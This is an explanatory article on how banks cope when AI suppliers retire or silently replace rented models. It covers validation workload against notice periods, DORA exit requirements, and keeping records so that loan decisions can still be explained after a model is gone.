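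Automatically rerouting requests to another model is convenient for a tool that summarises meetings, but returning an error is safer when the tool helps decide loans. Staff will notice that the tool has stopped, but they may not notice that another model is answering. A bank can look for silent changes by running the same test cases every morning and comparing the answers with earlier ones it has stored. If a new model decides 5% of cases differently, there is a 99% chance that at least one of 100 test cases will get a different decision. The bank first has to know how much the old model's answers vary from day to day, or it will mistake ordinary variation for a new model.

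### Why the same prompt gives different results

Developers usually adjust a prompt, the instructions they give a model, until one specific model responds as they want. A successor with different training may respond differently to the same prompt. Suppose a bank uses a model to flag unusual payments, and the old model flags 2% of 10,000 payments a day while the new one flags 5%. Even if the new model is more accurate, the same number of investigators now have to check 500 alerts a day instead of 200.

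A replacement model can score higher on a standard test and still fail tasks that the old model got right. Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash* reports that the new model scored 38.1% on a test of banking tasks, up from 30.9% for its predecessor, but 45.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult academic questions, down from 45.7%. On 1,000 banking tasks, the higher score would mean 72 more successes. The new model could have succeeded at 72 tasks that the old one failed and lost none, or succeeded at 122 and failed 50 that the old one got right. A bank that relied on the old model for those 50 tasks would be worse off.

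In *Regarding the deprecation schedule for gemini-3.1-flash-lite-preview on the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, a customer that used a Google model as the core criterion for its system's decisions wrote that even minor changes in the output posed a serious risk. The model was a preview, the type that suppliers tend to withdraw fastest.

AI companies can also remove settings. Customers used to be able to lower a model's "temperature" to make its answers less random and therefore easier to test, but Anthropic removed that setting from the October 2026 version of its programming interface. Google's instructions for customers leaving Gemini 2.5 Pro list the removal of such settings among the changes that can break an application.

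### Forty uses and sixty days

Suppose a bank uses one rented model for 40 purposes. The supplier gives 60 days' notice, and one team needs two weeks to validate the replacement for each use. A team can finish four validations in that time, so the bank needs ten teams working in parallel. For *U* uses, *N* days' notice and *v* days per validation, the number of teams is

*U* / ⌊*N*/*v*⌋, rounded up

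where the brackets mean that only completed validations count. The table applies this to actual notice periods.

| Notice | Example | Validations per team | Teams needed for 40 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 183 days | OpenAI's GPT-5 | 13 | 4 |
| 92 days | OpenAI's GPT-4o | 6 | 7 |
| 60 days | Anthropic's minimum | 4 | 10 |
| 45 days | AWS's shorter period | 3 | 14 |
| 29 days | Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 20 |

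These figures assume that the replacement passes every validation the first time. If it fails for a quarter of the uses, and each failure takes a week to repair and two weeks to revalidate, the bank needs about 13 teams for the 60-day case rather than ten.

Few banks have ten validation teams free. Sixty days contain about 42 working days, so a bank with three teams has about 126 team-days, enough for only 12 full validations by the deadline. It therefore has to rank its uses of the model and do less work on those that could do the least harm.

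| Risk rating | Uses | Working days per use | Total working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6 | 10 | 60 |
| Medium | 14 | 3 | 42 |
| Low | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| All | 40 | | 122 |

The bank has just enough time if only six uses are high-risk. If 15 are, the teams can validate 12 of them and have six working days left for everything else. The bank would have to switch off the other three high-risk uses and most of the remaining 25, or have staff do the work by hand. It should settle its risk ratings before any notice arrives, because it will be tempted to lower some of them when time is short.

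The order in which a bank validates its uses also depends on what happens if a use stops. Suppose the model drafts loan refusal letters and screens outgoing payments for fraud, and the bank rates both uses as high-risk. Staff can write the letters themselves for a few weeks, but they cannot check every payment. The bank should therefore validate the payment screening first.

The bank also has to find all 40 uses. Anthropic lets customers export their usage by model and by API key, the code that identifies an application to the supplier. The export is close to a complete list if the bank gave each use its own key. If all 40 share one key, it shows only that somebody at the bank is still using the old model.

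Starting to test the replacement model before the notice arrives helps more than anything else. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, its recommended replacement for Opus 4.5, on 22 September, two months before giving notice. A bank that began testing on the release date would have 122 days instead of 60 and would need five teams instead of ten.

Sometimes a customer cannot use the recommended replacement. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1*, a customer that had to process its data in Canada found that the suggested replacements appeared to run only elsewhere. Google made Gemini 3.8 Flash available in Canada on 9 November.

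### What supervisors expect

Supervisors hold an institution accountable for the AI it rents and expect it to limit, suspend or replace a supplier's service if the risk becomes too high. A bank that has prepared to leave a supplier is also better prepared when the supplier withdraws the model.

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025, requires an exit strategy for any outside technology service that supports a critical or important function. The firm must be able to leave without disrupting its business, breaching its regulatory duties or harming its service to clients. It must document its exit plans, test them sufficiently and review them periodically. It must also identify alternatives and plan how to move the service and its data to another supplier or back in-house.

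For the bank with 40 uses, the duty would probably cover payment screening but not meeting summaries. A plan that only names another supplier's model would be weak, because the bank would still need two weeks to validate that model for each use. A stronger plan keeps a second model validated for the few uses that cannot stop, which roughly doubles their validation work.

DORA also requires contracts for such services to include an adequate transition period, during which the supplier keeps providing the service, but it does not set the number of days. It is unclear how much this helps when a supplier retires a single model, because the contract usually continues and the supplier can argue that it is still providing the service through the successor.

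### Explaining a decision after the model has gone

Suppose the bank refused a loan on 20 November 2026 with the help of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the applicant complains in January. The bank can no longer run the model. If it kept good records, it can show the model's input and output, but it cannot find out whether the answer would have changed if the applicant's income had been €5,000 higher. The EU's top court has suggested this kind of explanation.

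Rerunning a language model can show how close a decision was, although the test is imperfect because the model's answers vary. If a bank repeated a request 20 times and the model recommended refusal in 11 of them, the applicant would have good reason to ask for a new decision. Nobody can run this test after the AI company retires the model.

The bank therefore has to collect the evidence while the model is still available. For each decision, it needs to store the full prompt, the documents the model read, the exact model version, the output and what the reviewer did with it. A supplier's standard logs may not be enough. On 30 October, Google Cloud introduced logs of individual requests, which record the model, the response time and any error, but not the prompt or the answer. Prompts kept with the supplier may also become unavailable. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the closing date for its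 stored, reusable prompts and for the service in which customers tested their applications.

A bank can also give the rented model a smaller part in the decision. The language model might only extract the applicant's income from payslips, while the bank uses its own scoring formula to decide on the loan. The bank can then rerun the formula years later with a different income, and a person can check the extracted figure against the payslip.

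Canada's Guideline E-23 recommends keeping a retired model as a benchmark. A bank usually cannot do this with a model it rents, but during the notice period it can run a fixed set of past cases through both the old model and its replacement and store the answers.

### Preserved weights

Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models for the long term. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and the model cannot run without them. Anthropic says it hopes to make past models publicly available again "at some point", but it has set no date. The commitment gives customers no access, so the bank could not use the preserved weights to answer the applicant in January.

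OpenAI says some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity and keep using a model after its shutdown date. AWS also allows a customer to arrange continued access privately with a model's maker. Keeping a large model running all year to answer a few complaints would be expensive, so a bank might instead ask for a contract term that lets it send a limited number of requests to a retired model until the period for customer complaints ends.

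Alternatively, the bank can run its own copy of a model whose developer has published the weights. No supplier can withdraw or silently replace that copy, so the bank can keep it for as long as complaints are possible. But the bank has to pay for the computers and fix security problems itself, and it still has to decide when the model is too old to use.
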